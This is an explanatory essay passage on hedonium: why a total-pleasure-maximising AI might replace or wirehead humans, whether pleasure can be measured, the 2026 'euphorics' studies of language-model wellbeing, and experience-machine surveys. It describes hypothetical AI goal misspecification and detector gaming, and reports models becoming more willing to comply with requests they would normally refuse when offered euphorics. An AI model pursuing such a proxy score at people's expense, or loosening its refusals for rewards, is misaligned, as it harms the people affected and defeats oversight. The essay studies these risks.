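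"Hedonium" has a clearer history. The EA Forum entry credits it to Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Shulman defined it as computronium that produces the maximum pleasure per unit of energy, and named its opposite, dolorium, which produces the maximum pain per unit of energy. Bostrom used "hedonium" in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage about an AI whose final goal is hedonism.

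Some of these writers came to the idea through ethics rather than worries about badly programmed machines. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) suggests that classical utilitarianism may have a "disguised implication": once biotechnology is mature, we should convert the world into utilitronium. We would then have a duty to start the shockwave by launching von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the materials they find. The essay explains that the theory's founders wrote for legislators, not for biologists or computer scientists. It also says that for the foreseeable future even strict utilitarians should aim for intelligent bliss that varies with circumstances rather than uniform pleasure. An AI with total pleasure as its goal could also convert the world into utilitronium, without holding any view about ethics.

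### Why people are a poor use of energy

The derivation assumes that the AI's goal is the sum of all pleasure, that it has a fixed amount of energy to spend each second, and that twice the energy buys twice the pleasure from any given source. Let p_i be the pleasure that source i yields per joule, and x_i the number of joules that the AI gives it each second. The AI then maximises

total pleasure = p_1x_1 + p_2x_2 + … + p_nx_n

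where the x's add up to its energy budget. Moving one joule from source j to source i changes the total by p_i − p_j, so all the energy ends up with the best source, just as all the resources went to stimulation when the alternative was ordinary life.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Suppose it yields 1 unit of pleasure a second, and suppose the AI can build a circuit that runs on 0.001 watts and yields 0.01 units a second. (The pleasure figures and the circuit are invented.) The power for one brain could run 20,000 circuits, which together would yield 200 units a second, or 200 times as much pleasure per joule as the brain.

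This comparison understates the person's energy use, because a brain needs a body. A resting body uses about 100 watts, which makes the advantage 1,000 to 1. If heating, transport and everything else in an ordinary life bring the figure to 2,000 watts, the advantage becomes 20,000 to 1.

Stimulating the brain wouldn't necessarily keep it from being replaced. An electrode that multiplied the person's pleasure by 100 would raise the brain's yield to 5 units per joule, still half the circuit's. An AI with this goal might wirehead people until it could build something that produced more pleasure per joule.

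Even an AI that doubts whether such a circuit would feel anything may prefer it to the brain. If the AI maximises expected pleasure and gives the circuits a 1% chance of working as intended, their expected yield is 0.1 units per joule, twice the unstimulated brain's. The AI would prefer the brain only if it put the chance below 0.5%.

*Dulling the Bite of Mere Addition* questions the common assumption that the beings that give a society its value must also produce its wealth. If robots that feel nothing can do the work, the beings that enjoy the results need not be able to do anything. In that case, people would not be needed as workers, even though hedonium can't maintain its own power supply.

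The AI would gain very little by taking the Earth from us. Shulman points out that the Sun's output is several orders of magnitude greater than the energy that goes into life on Earth. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI could leave us that light and collect the rest. Doing so would still mean giving up a little pleasure, and its goal gives it no reason to give up any. If the goal also gave people's survival a modest value of its own, sparing them could easily be the better plan.

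### Bostrom's economies

The circuit in this example is hypothetical, but Bostrom describes how an AI might come close to it. His AI makes computronium and uses it to run euphoric digital minds. It then omits from these minds everything that pleasure doesn't require.

The AI could begin by simulating only the brain's reward circuitry and leaving out memory, perception, language and planning, because a mind in permanent euphoria has nothing to remember or decide. It could also simulate the reward circuitry more coarsely, for instance by calculating the average activity of a group of nerve cells instead of the chemistry inside each one.

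Lookup tables would save more computation. A program that would otherwise repeat a calculation can store the answer and look it up, and euphoria that never changes might involve a lot of repetition. Finally, several minds might share most of the machinery their experiences depend on.

Moderate savings at each step would be enough for an advantage of 200 to 1, because the savings multiply. The figures below are invented.

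| What the AI runs | Watts needed for 1 unit of pleasure a second | Advantage over the brain |
|---|---|---|
| A whole brain | 20 | 1 |
| Only the reward circuitry, at a fifth of the power | 4 | 5 |
| The same circuitry, simulated at a tenth of the cost | 0.4 | 50 |
| The same, with lookup tables for half the work | 0.2 | 100 |
| Three such minds sharing three quarters of their machinery | 0.1 | 200 |

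In the last row, each mind's share of the power covers the quarter that it has to itself and a third of the shared three quarters, which comes to half the original power. The result is 0.1 watts for 1 unit, the same yield per watt as 0.001 watts for 0.01 units.

Nobody knows the real figures. *illusionists should try to build hedonium*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that nobody has built hedonium, tried to build it or planned how to. But the derivation requires only that some source produce more pleasure per joule than a human life does, and evolution did not select human brains to produce pleasure efficiently.

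Bostrom's AI takes every shortcut that preserves pleasure "according to its definition of pleasure", which its designers wrote or it learned. If pleasure requires something that the definition leaves out, such as a memory of the previous moment, the AI will remove it to save energy and won't record a loss. The definition must also specify how to count minds. If three minds that share all their machinery count as three, the AI can triple its score without using more resources.

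### Pleasure and pain per joule

Shulman's essay isn't mainly about AI. He wanted to know how a hedonistic utilitarian should value a future in which civilisations spread through the galaxy. Even a civilisation that spent only a small fraction of its resources on hedonium or dolorium would produce so much pleasure or pain that humans and animals would hardly affect the total. If H is the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule and D is the pain that dolorium yields, then roughly

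net value = H × (energy expected to go into hedonium) − D × (energy expected to go into dolorium)

Shulman argues that, by default, we should expect H and D to be equal. If pleasure has to be connected to memory, decisions or conscious reflection, so does pain, and the connections take the same energy in both cases. The future is then good on balance if more energy goes into hedonium than into dolorium, and he thinks even quite weak benevolence could bring this about. Suppose civilisations use 3 joules on hedonium for every joule on dolorium. If H and D are both 10, the net value is 30 − 10 = 20. If D is 50, it is 30 − 50 = −20, so the conclusion depends a good deal on the assumption that H and D are equal.

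The worst pain humans experience may be stronger than their greatest pleasure. Shulman attributes this to evolution. A fatal injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while a single sexual act adds a few at most, so natural selection would favor animals that feel the injury more strongly. The designer of hedonium would have no such reason to limit pleasure.

Gwern objected in the comments that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that pain is easy to cause by stimulating a nerve, whereas pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that injuries occur in one place and are easy to detect, so evolution could wire them directly to pain, while what is good for an animal is harder to identify. An artificial mind doesn't have to inherit this wiring. His reply answers the biological objection but doesn't establish that H and D are equal, which he presents only as a default.

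Knutsson points out that comparing energy efficiency covers only hardware that already exists and leaves out what it takes to design and build it. Even if finished hedonium and dolorium were equally efficient, dolorium might be easier to make.

Another commenter argued that hedonium and dolorium would tend to appear together. If a powerful group wanted to fill space with pleasure, its rivals could extort resources from it by threatening to create vast amounts of pain. If nobody powerful cared about pleasure, there would be nobody to threaten, but also little hedonium. The commenter also expected groups that used their resources to create bliss to lose out to groups that used theirs to expand. These arguments suggest that hedonium is more likely to come from a single AI that nobody can challenge than from many competing groups.

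An unchallenged AI that maximised pleasure minus pain would have no reason to make dolorium, but it would make only dolorium if its designers mistakenly reversed a sign in its goal, as in Everitt and colleagues' grid of rocks and diamonds.

### Goals that lead elsewhere

The derivation assumes that the AI maximises total pleasure across all minds. An AI that maximised average pleasure would not build the circuits. Adding 20,000 circuits at 0.01 units each to a world with one person at 1 unit raises the total from 1 to 201, but lowers the average from 1 to about 0.01. The AI would instead look for the most intense pleasure that a single mind can have, however much energy that took, and it would have reason to eliminate every mind that fell short of this, including ours. Creating more minds at that maximum would not raise the average.

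A goal that counts only the pleasure of people now alive gives the AI no reason to make hedonium, because new minds would add nothing to its score. Such a goal leads to human wireheading, perhaps with great efforts to keep those people alive as long as possible. The designers would also have to specify how much of a person the AI may replace before they stop being the same person. Without such a limit, the AI could apply the resource savings Bostrom describes to each person until only the reward circuitry was left. If the goal refers to "humans" in general and not just to those already alive, the AI has a reason to manufacture whatever counts as a human and takes the fewest resources to make.

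Forethought's *The Saturation View* notes that, on many theories of how to value populations, the best possible future is almost entirely a monoculture, such as a universe tiled with hedonium. The essay explores a theory that avoids this by valuing variety, though its author doesn't claim that we should accept the theory outright.

A simple formula, which is not from the essay, shows how variety can help. The value of each kind of experience is the square root of the total pleasure of that kind, so further copies add less and less. If circuits produce 200 times as much pleasure per unit of energy as human lives, the AI does best by dividing its energy between them in the same ratio, which gives human lives about 0.5%. That share of the Sun's output is about ten million times as much sunlight as the Earth receives.

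Human lives get a smaller share if there are many kinds of circuit. With 1,000 kinds, each as efficient as the first, they get about one part in 200,000. Even that is far more than they have now, but nearly all the variety would be among circuits. A designer who wanted to preserve human life would have to make sure the AI's measure of variety gave enough weight to how human lives differ from everything else.

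### When intense pleasure is expensive

The derivation also assumes that twice the energy produces twice the pleasure. The economist Philip Trammell drops this assumption in a blog post, *The potatium shockwave* (2019), which considers robots that copy themselves and turn planets into pleasure. If each further improvement to an experience takes more resources than the last, the robots would produce more pleasure in total by making many mediocre experiences than by optimising each planet fully. The title seems to allude to the philosopher Derek Parfit's image of a drab existence of muzak and potatoes.

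The two models below are invented illustrations of this argument, not Trammell's own equations. In the simpler one, a mind with pleasure of intensity u requires 1 + u² units of resources. The 1 is the overhead for having a mind at all, and u² is the amount needed to produce the pleasure, which rises with intensity. The AI has 10,100 units.

| Intensity of each mind | Cost of each mind | Number of minds | Total pleasure |
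|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 8,080 | 4,040 |
| 1 | 2 | 5,050 | 5,050 |
| 2 | 5 | 2,020 | 4,040 |
| 10 | 101 | 100 | 1,000 |

The AI makes 5,050 minds with pleasure of intensity 1, although it could have made minds ten times as happy. Very faint pleasures also do badly because overhead uses up nearly all the resources.

If the overhead is f instead of 1, the best intensity is √f, so cutting the overhead to 0.01 lowers the best intensity to 0.1. Shared machinery, the last of Bostrom's economies, would reduce the overhead of each mind, so it could lead the AI to make more minds, each less happy. But if each further unit of intensity took fewer resources than the last, the AI would make each mind's pleasure as intense as it could. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how pleasure works, and nobody knows how the resources it requires change with its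 intensity.

The table resembles Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which *Population Ethics and Indeterminacy* treats as a central problem in population ethics. The conclusion is that for any large population of people with excellent lives, there is some much larger population that would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit's claim is about which population is better, while Trammell's argument is about costs and gives a reason why a maximiser of total pleasure might choose the larger, less happy population.

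The two definitions of hedonium also differ in which minds they include when each unit of pleasure takes more resources at higher intensities. The minds of intensity 1 don't fit LessWrong's description of a substance "in a constant state of supreme bliss", but they do fit Shulman's definition, since no other minds in the table yield more pleasure for the resources they use. Neither definition gives the AI a reason to keep human beings, because it would still look for the mind that could reach the chosen intensity with the fewest resources.

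Trammell's robots also have to decide whether to use a planet's resources there or to send more robots elsewhere. Suppose each planet has 100 units of resource, and spending x units on pleasure there yields 10√x units of pleasure. The robots can spend the rest on settling other planets. There is no time for further settlement after that, so the new arrivals spend all their resources on pleasure and produce 100 units of it per planet. The figures are averages over many planets, so they can include fractions of a settlement.

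| Cost of settling another planet | Resources spent at home | Pleasure at home | Pleasure on new planets | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 20 | 240 | 260 |
| 100 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

When settling another planet takes few resources, the robots produce only the easiest pleasures at home before moving on. With more time, they would do even less at home. If the settlers in the top row could send out settlers of their own, each new planet would be worth 260 units instead of 100, and pleasure on the first planet would fall from 20 to about 8. Trammell adds that a finite time horizon generally makes the robots optimise more fully, because expanding through space brings diminishing returns. In the bottom row, settling another planet takes more resources than it is worth, so the robots stay and spend all 100 units on pleasure.

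## What would count as pleasure, and whether it can be measured

Figures for pleasure per joule assume that an AI can measure pleasure as it measures energy. To maximise pleasure, an AI would need a definition specifying which arrangements of matter feel pleasure and how much. The definition would also have to be correct for arrangements nobody has ever seen.

A very accurate definition of pleasure can still fail. Suppose designers test a pleasure detector on 10,000 kinds of system, from human brains to simple circuits, and it is right about all but one. The exception is a circuit that feels nothing but scores as highly as a happy person, using a hundredth of the energy that any other system needs for that score. An AI that maximizes the total score will put all its energy into this circuit, so nothing it makes will feel anything. The figures are invented, and in reality nobody has the correct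 answers to test a detector against.

The definition of pleasure must be correct for the system that scores highest per joule. A mistake is especially likely there, because a system that feels nothing can save whatever energy feeling requires.

Designers might look to neuroscience for a better definition of pleasure, but how hard an animal works for a reward does not always match how much it enjoys the reward.

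### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues began measuring rats' reactions to rewards by filming the rats' faces. Rats, like human babies, stick out their tongues rhythmically when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. The researchers ran a liquid into a rat's mouth through a thin tube and counted these movements. The rat didn't have to do anything to get the liquid, so the count measured "liking", the reaction to a reward, separately from "wanting", the motivation to obtain it.

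In the 1980s, many neuroscientists believed that dopamine produced pleasure. In 1989 Berridge, Venier and Robinson reported on rats in which a toxin had destroyed almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. The rats stopped eating and needed tube feeding to survive, but they still made the usual faces when sugar reached their mouths. In 2003 Peciña, Berridge and colleagues tested mutant mice with about 70% more dopamine than normal in the gaps between brain cells. These mice ran to a sweet reward with fewer pauses and distractions, but their faces showed no extra liking for it.

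Other chemicals did change liking. In 2005 Peciña and Berridge injected an opioid drug into the nucleus accumbens of rats, a structure deep in the forebrain. In one spot of about a cubic millimetre, the drug made the rats react much more positively to sugar. Elsewhere in the nucleus accumbens, it made them eat more without increasing their liking. The spot is one of the hedonic hotspots that Muehlhauser and Helm mention. The philosopher Iwan Williams cites this research in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) as evidence that liking and wanting depend on different brain networks and chemical messengers.

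Berridge and Valenstein published the experiment most relevant to Olds and Milner's rats in 1991. They used electrodes in the hypothalamus that made rats eat eagerly whenever the current was on. If the current made food more enjoyable, the rats should have reacted more positively to sugar during stimulation. They didn't, and if anything they gaped more, which is a sign of distaste. Rats will typically also press a lever to turn on electrodes of this kind, so the rats that pressed thousands of times an hour may have wanted the stimulation intensely but enjoyed it little.

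The experiment doesn't prove that the current felt like nothing, because a rat might have enjoyed it without finding the sugar any sweeter. Facial reactions are also an imperfect measure of feeling, since Grill and Norgren found in 1978 that rats make them even after surgery disconnects the forebrain from the brainstem.

### What patients reported

Human patients can describe what stimulation feels like, though there are few cases and some come from experiments that would be unacceptable today. In 1963, the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a man with narcolepsy who could press buttons to stimulate several parts of his own brain. The man most often pressed the button for the septal region. He said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm. But he never reached one, and his sometimes frantic pressing frustrated him.

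Heath's best-known patient, B-19, pressed a button as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers took it away. Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure and warmth. Berridge has argued that the published descriptions fit sexual arousal and an urge to press again better than they fit intense pleasure. The case is weak evidence for either view, because it comes from an attempt to make a gay man heterosexual and readers have only the experimenters' account.

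In 1986 Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose chronic pain was treated with an electrode in her thalamus, deep in the brain. She discovered that the stimulation also aroused her sexually, and at her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

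Some electrodes do seem to make people happy. In 2012 Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins described a man who had an electrode in the nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. He felt happier as his doctors raised the voltage, until the happiness became overwhelming and he preferred a lower setting.

A wire in the "pleasure centre" may therefore produce pleasure, a drive to repeat the stimulation, or both, depending on where it is. An AI can't infer from the drive alone that there is pleasure too. Suppose, using invented figures, that one site makes people press 5,000 times an hour and gives them 2 units of pleasure, while another makes them press 300 times and gives them 8. An AI that measured pleasure by counting presses would choose the first site for everyone, producing more craving but less pleasure. Marcus's dopamine drip might have much the same effect.

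This doesn't refute the argument for human wireheading, which requires only some way to produce pleasure with few resources. An AI with a correct definition of pleasure would look for ways to stimulate the hotspots instead.

### Armstrong's semantic problem

Hedonium has no facial expressions to record and may not be able to answer questions. Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, argues that a very simple system might not be happy at all, because nothing about it makes its states count as happiness. He starts with the crudest hedonium he can think of, a program that sets a variable called "My_happiness" to its maximum and keeps repeating that it has ultimate happiness. The program's happiness is only a label, because if English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same unchanged program would be a record of ultimate suffering.

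Armstrong thinks a system's symbols mean something only if they correspond to something in a world that the system deals with. He imagines several processes that go through the same steps as Napoleon's brain during a battle. Napoleon's brain can predict what will happen next and learn from its mistakes, and so can an artificial copy in a real or simulated world. But the same steps might occur in a Boltzmann brain, a brain-like arrangement of matter that forms by chance and soon disintegrates. Its thoughts about the battle correspond to nothing around it, so Armstrong denies that it understands anything.

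He applies this to the possible parts of a blissful experience. If the experience includes a happy memory, the system must store, retrieve and use memories so thoroughly that someone who found the memory labelled "spatula" would still have to conclude that it was a memory. If the experience includes an expectation, the system must be capable of surprise, and it should sometimes be right and sometimes wrong. A program that runs identically a trillion times is either right every time or wrong every time, so it is doubtful that it expects anything.

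Hedonium that met these conditions would have to be larger and more varied than people usually imagine. Armstrong says he would probably not object to a universe of such agents if they were also extremely happy, but he doubts that "hedonium" would be the right word for them.

The argument works well against any definition that relies on labels. However, it depends on the assumption that happiness has to be about something, and a warm bath can be pleasant without involving a memory or a prediction. If pleasure is a simple feeling, renaming it doesn't change it.

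As Williams explains, evaluativists hold that a pleasant experience represents something as good. This partly supports Armstrong, but they usually mean a representation more basic than a considered judgement, which might require much less machinery than human memory. Other philosophers think that pleasant states needn't represent anything and are distinguished by their role in the mind, such as making an animal want to continue what it is doing.

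If pleasure has no necessary connection with anything else a system does, a single flickering transistor could be feeling intense pleasure. No observation of the transistor would count for or against this, so a designer who held this view could not check the AI's definition of pleasure.

Armstrong's position has an awkward consequence for human wireheading. A wireheaded woman might be in such constant bliss that she never uses her memory or forms an expectation. If unused abilities contribute nothing, she is in the same position as someone who has lost them, and Armstrong would have reason to doubt that she is happy. Many people would find it easier to believe that she feels wonderful but has lost everything else.

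Even if Armstrong is right that some structure is necessary, it needn't be as complex as a human mind. Rats have memories and expectations, and they can be surprised. An AI could satisfy his conditions with vast numbers of rat-like minds in varied surroundings. This would lower the pleasure per joule, but the AI would still have no use for people.

### A lookup table and a reward circuit

Bostrom expects a pleasure-maximising AI to save computation by using lookup tables and stripped-down reward circuitry, among other shortcuts. If the AI simulates one second of euphoria, stores the result, and then reads it a thousand times a second, its score rises a thousand times faster than before.

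Armstrong's argument is a reason to doubt that looking up a stored result in a table counts as pleasure. A program that looks up its happiness elsewhere contains only a pointer to it, and if someone changed the stored entry, the same program would "mean" something else. The view that pleasure is a simple feeling leaves open whether the feeling accompanies the calculation, in which case the AI produced one second of euphoria and nothing since, or the result, in which case every reading might count. A definition of pleasure would have to specify which, and it is hard to see how an experiment could settle the question.

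Suppose the AI builds a tiny electronic copy of a hedonic hotspot and keeps it active, with no senses, memory or body. Armstrong would say this circuit has nothing to be happy about. If pleasure is a simple feeling that hotspot activity produces by itself, the circuit might be as happy as anything can be. But if hotspots add a pleasant gloss to sensations, as Muehlhauser and Helm report, a circuit without sensations may have nothing to add it to. Peciña and Berridge's injections don't settle this, because the rats had whole brains and were tasting sugar.

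Designers who couldn't decide between these views might tell the AI to count pleasure only in complete, animal-like minds. They would give up a lot of hedonium if the simpler systems do feel pleasure, but avoid filling space with tables and circuits that feel nothing.

### Functional wellbeing in 56 models

Language models answer questions about how they feel, so researchers can test whether their answers are consistent. *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, studies what it calls functional wellbeing, meaning behaviour in an AI system that resembles having good and bad experiences. The term does not imply that the system feels anything.

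As Williams describes the method, the researchers gave each of 56 models pairs of "experiences", most of them transcripts of conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part. The transcripts covered more than 300 categories, including clerical chores, creative work and abuse from users. The model had to say which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". The researchers then looked for scores that would predict its choices. Each experience gets an average score μ and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistency, and the probability that the model prefers A to B is

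P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which converts the gap between the scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 2.3, B scores 0.7 and both spreads are 1, it is about 87%. A model that answered at random would have no scores that predicted its choices well. Most models were reasonably consistent, and larger ones more so.

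The researchers also found a zero point separating good experiences from bad. The Center for AI Safety lists these scores among others. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a commentator's guide to the paper, attributes them to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Type of conversation | Score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
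| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| Writing low-quality text for search engines | −1.17 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| User attempting a jailbreak | −1.63 |

A jailbreak, an attempt to trick a model into breaking its rules, scores worse than a conversation with someone in crisis. The guide reports the paper's tentative explanation that safety training may have changed how models score experiences as well as what they say. If so, the scores may partly measure what developers have trained models to reject.

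The researchers compared these scores with models' own ratings, from 1 to 7, of their happiness after an experience. The correlation averaged 0.47 across 42 models and tended to be higher in more capable ones. A correlation of 0.47 is moderate, with one measure accounting for only about 22% of the variation in the other.

Models could also call a function to end the conversation, and they tended to do so more often in conversations with low scores, though this link was much stronger in some models than in others. The researchers also trained probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity, on 12 models. The probes predicted preferences with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for scores fitted directly to the models' choices.

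A separate study offers some evidence that such measures agree. *New experimental paper on LLM welfare*, a post announcing the research by Valen Tagliabue and a co-author, reports that models' stated preferences broadly matched their behaviour when they moved around a virtual environment and chose conversation topics.

### Euphorics

The researchers then tried to create inputs, which they call euphorics, that models would prefer to everything else. They made text euphorics by reinforcement learning, rewarding wording that models chose in hypothetical comparisons. One describes sunlight through leaves, the smell of fresh bread and a loved one's hand. The Center for AI Safety reports that in contrived settings models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. Its newsletter, *AISN #72*, mentions a preference for cosy afternoons over curing cancer.

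These results show that training an input to win comparisons can produce rankings that few people would endorse. They are less alarming than they sound, because the models were comparing descriptions and no lives depended on the answers.

Image euphorics begin as random noise. At each step, the procedure slightly adjusts every pixel to make the model prefer the image more. According to the guide, the score for one image shown to the model Qwen 2.5 VL 72B began near −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps, and levelled off near +4.5 during a 500-step run. The finished images still look like static to people, but models describe them as kittens, baby pandas, smiling faces or a Buddha in a garden.

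The procedure used only the model's preferences between pairs, but other measures changed too. The guide gives these results:

- Models' average rating of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their open-ended writing became more positive.
- The proportion of experiences in a standard set that were not confidently negative rose from 79.3% to 96.3%.
- Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming did not fall noticeably.
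- An image made for one model had little or no effect on another.

In another experiment, a model repeatedly chose between four unlabelled options and saw an image from the one it picked. One option led to euphoric images, two to ordinary images and one to images optimised to be as unpleasant as possible. Over 100 rounds, three models chose the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

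Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, compares this behaviour to addiction and reports that models promised more euphorics became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse. The guide puts the increase in unsafe compliance at no more than 10 percentage points in most cases, and usually below 5.

Ren and colleagues say current systems are "not necessarily conscious" and take no position on whether they are. But they advise against scaling up work on dysphorics, the unpleasant counterparts of euphorics, in case a model can suffer.

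### One underlying state or several misled measures

The measures moved together, and the researchers take this as evidence that they reflect one underlying state. If preferences, ratings and cheerful writing were unrelated habits, there would be no reason to expect an image optimised for preference to change the other two. General confusion is also an unlikely explanation, because the models kept their abilities.

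But the measures all come from the same model looking at the same image, so they aren't independent in the way a blood test and a questionnaire are. One error early in the process could shift all of them at once. If static makes the model's visual system register kittens and rainbows, the model may choose the image, rate it highly and write cheerfully about it for the same reasons it would if shown a photograph of kittens.

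But being misled about the image doesn't rule out pleasure. Someone who mistakes a doll for a baby may be truly delighted to see it. The static clearly misleads the model about what is in front of it, but it might still cause an internal state that works like pleasure. It might equally cause only a representation of something that people find pleasant.

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino in an interview that a model's apparent feelings might be its own, or the model might be playing a character and representing what a helpful assistant would feel. Williams, whose research was supported by a fellowship at the Center, adds that asking a model which experience made it happier assumes that it can be happy, and this may prompt it to play such a part. He points to research at Anthropic that found internal patterns for emotions such as fear and joy in one of its Claude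 models. The model used the same patterns for its own character, for the user and for people in stories, so they may be closer to beliefs about someone's emotions than to emotions.

Williams also questions the test in which models could end a conversation. A model that had learned which topics were inappropriate might both end such conversations and report that they made it sad, without displeasure causing either. He notes that no corresponding test let a model ask for more of something it liked. The experiment with four options partly fills that gap, but it has the same problem as Olds and Milner's experiment with rats. Returning to an option repeatedly is evidence of wanting, and nobody has found a measure of liking in language models equivalent to a rat's facial expressions.

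A better test would keep the conversation the same and change only the suspected state. Williams suggests altering a model's internal activity along the direction that the Center's probes identified, then checking whether the model ends the conversation. He describes a similar experiment by Gilg and colleagues, in which pushing one model's activity along a "preference" direction made it choose tasks it would otherwise have avoided. But the method didn't work on a larger model, and removing the direction from the first model hardly affected its natural choices. This suggests that the researchers had found at most part of what drives the choices. The experiment also measured choices, which are again closer to wanting than to liking.

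*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether several measures agree, whether the supposed state predicts behaviour outside the situation that produced it, and whether a model trained to have different welfare still differs from the original when both receive the same conversation history. For euphorics, the measures agree fairly well. The changes in writing and repeated choice are some evidence of wider effects, but they occurred with the images present. The last test doesn't apply to euphorics because they are inputs and don't retrain the model.

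A change could improve every sign of a model's welfare without making the model better off. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* discusses an internal direction that affects a model's confidence, expressed mood and willingness to help, but also tracks whether the model is succeeding at its task. Pushing a failing model along this direction might improve every sign of welfare by making the model less able to recognise that it is failing. The post therefore recommends also checking that the model can still monitor its progress.

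The evidence so far suggests that the Center's measures reflect some shared influence rather than a set of unrelated habits, but it doesn't show that this influence is pleasure, even in a functional sense. It could be a preference, a judgement about what is good, or a representation of how a character would feel. An AI whose goal was to maximise functional wellbeing would have no reason to find out which. It could raise its score by showing each model a screen of static made for that model, whether or not any of them was better off.

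## Would a universe of pure pleasure be a bad outcome?

Even if designers learned to measure pleasure, and their AI made hedonium that felt as good as anything can, it would still be an open question whether a universe full of it would be good. Whether anyone could permissibly impose it on people who refused is a separate question, and the answers can differ. A surgeon may correctly judge that an operation would help a patient and still have no right to perform it without her consent. Someone who sees nothing worthwhile in a life of brain stimulation may still think that adults are free to choose one.

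### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked readers to imagine floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. The machine would make them think and feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and they could choose their experiences in advance. In the 1974 version, a session lasted two years. In a 1989 version, the choice was for life, users forgot that they had plugged in, and friendly beings from another galaxy provided the machines. In both versions, everyone else could plug in too, so nobody had to stay behind to help others.

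Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. We want to do certain things, he argued, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine confines us to a reality that people have made. If these are good reasons, pleasure isn't the only thing that makes a life go well.

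People's refusal to enter the experience machine doesn't by itself prove that contact with reality is valuable. Most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't care about it is not necessarily mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Many people care about contact with reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is supposed to be that it really is valuable. The argument fails if something else explains the refusals better.

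Yudkowsky's *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) recounts a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock about a similar choice. Stock had predicted that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery and that real research could not compete. Yudkowsky replied that he would never take them. In his view, a discovery has its full value only if it is genuine and somebody takes joy in it. He accepts that art nobody ever sees would be worthless, so he agrees with hedonists that experience is necessary, but he denies that it is enough.

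Yudkowsky also cares how people come to be happy. He would consider a future worse if a hidden puppet master had arranged it, even if nobody living in it ever found out. A hedonist has to say that the puppet master makes the outcome worse only if someone feels worse because of him.

Nozick's experience machine is a less extreme proposal than hedonium. Its user chooses to enter, survives, and has varied experiences of love and work. Hedonium may contain a single feeling, and making it may require killing everyone. People who reject the machine will probably reject hedonium more firmly, but accepting the machine does not commit someone to accepting hedonium.

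### What people choose when researchers ask them

Nozick did not test his prediction that people would refuse to enter the experience machine. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave the 1974 scenario to first-year philosophy and marketing students, and most of them refused.

Felipe De Brigard's *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) reversed the choice. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes the scenario, a man comes to your door, explains that your life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave versions of this scenario to 72 American undergraduates. He told some nothing about their real lives, some that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and some that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

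Weijers saw that this made the machine the familiar option, so he wrote a more balanced case. A stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has enjoyed the machine far more. Participants were asked which would be better for Boris from now on. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and recruited 81 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

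In *Nozick's Experience Machine*, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill. Kelly Inglis (2021) came closest to testing hedonium in *The Universal Pure Pleasure Machine*. She described a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant heroin-like high, with no simulated life, and asked whether this was a good future that we should desire to achieve.

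| Study | Choice | Share favouring the machine, pill or pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Plug in, in Nozick's scenario | 16% of 79 |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay, real life in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay, real life rich and in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, happier in the machine | about 55% of some 80 |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 10% of 81 |
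| Hindriks and Douven | Plug in, in a short version of Nozick's scenario | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill for pleasant experiences | 53% |
| Inglis | Everyone on the pure pleasure machine | 5.3% |

De Brigard attributes his results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. On this view, people want to keep the life they have, or imagine having, whether it is in reality or in a machine. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that risk aversion may influence these choices and points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

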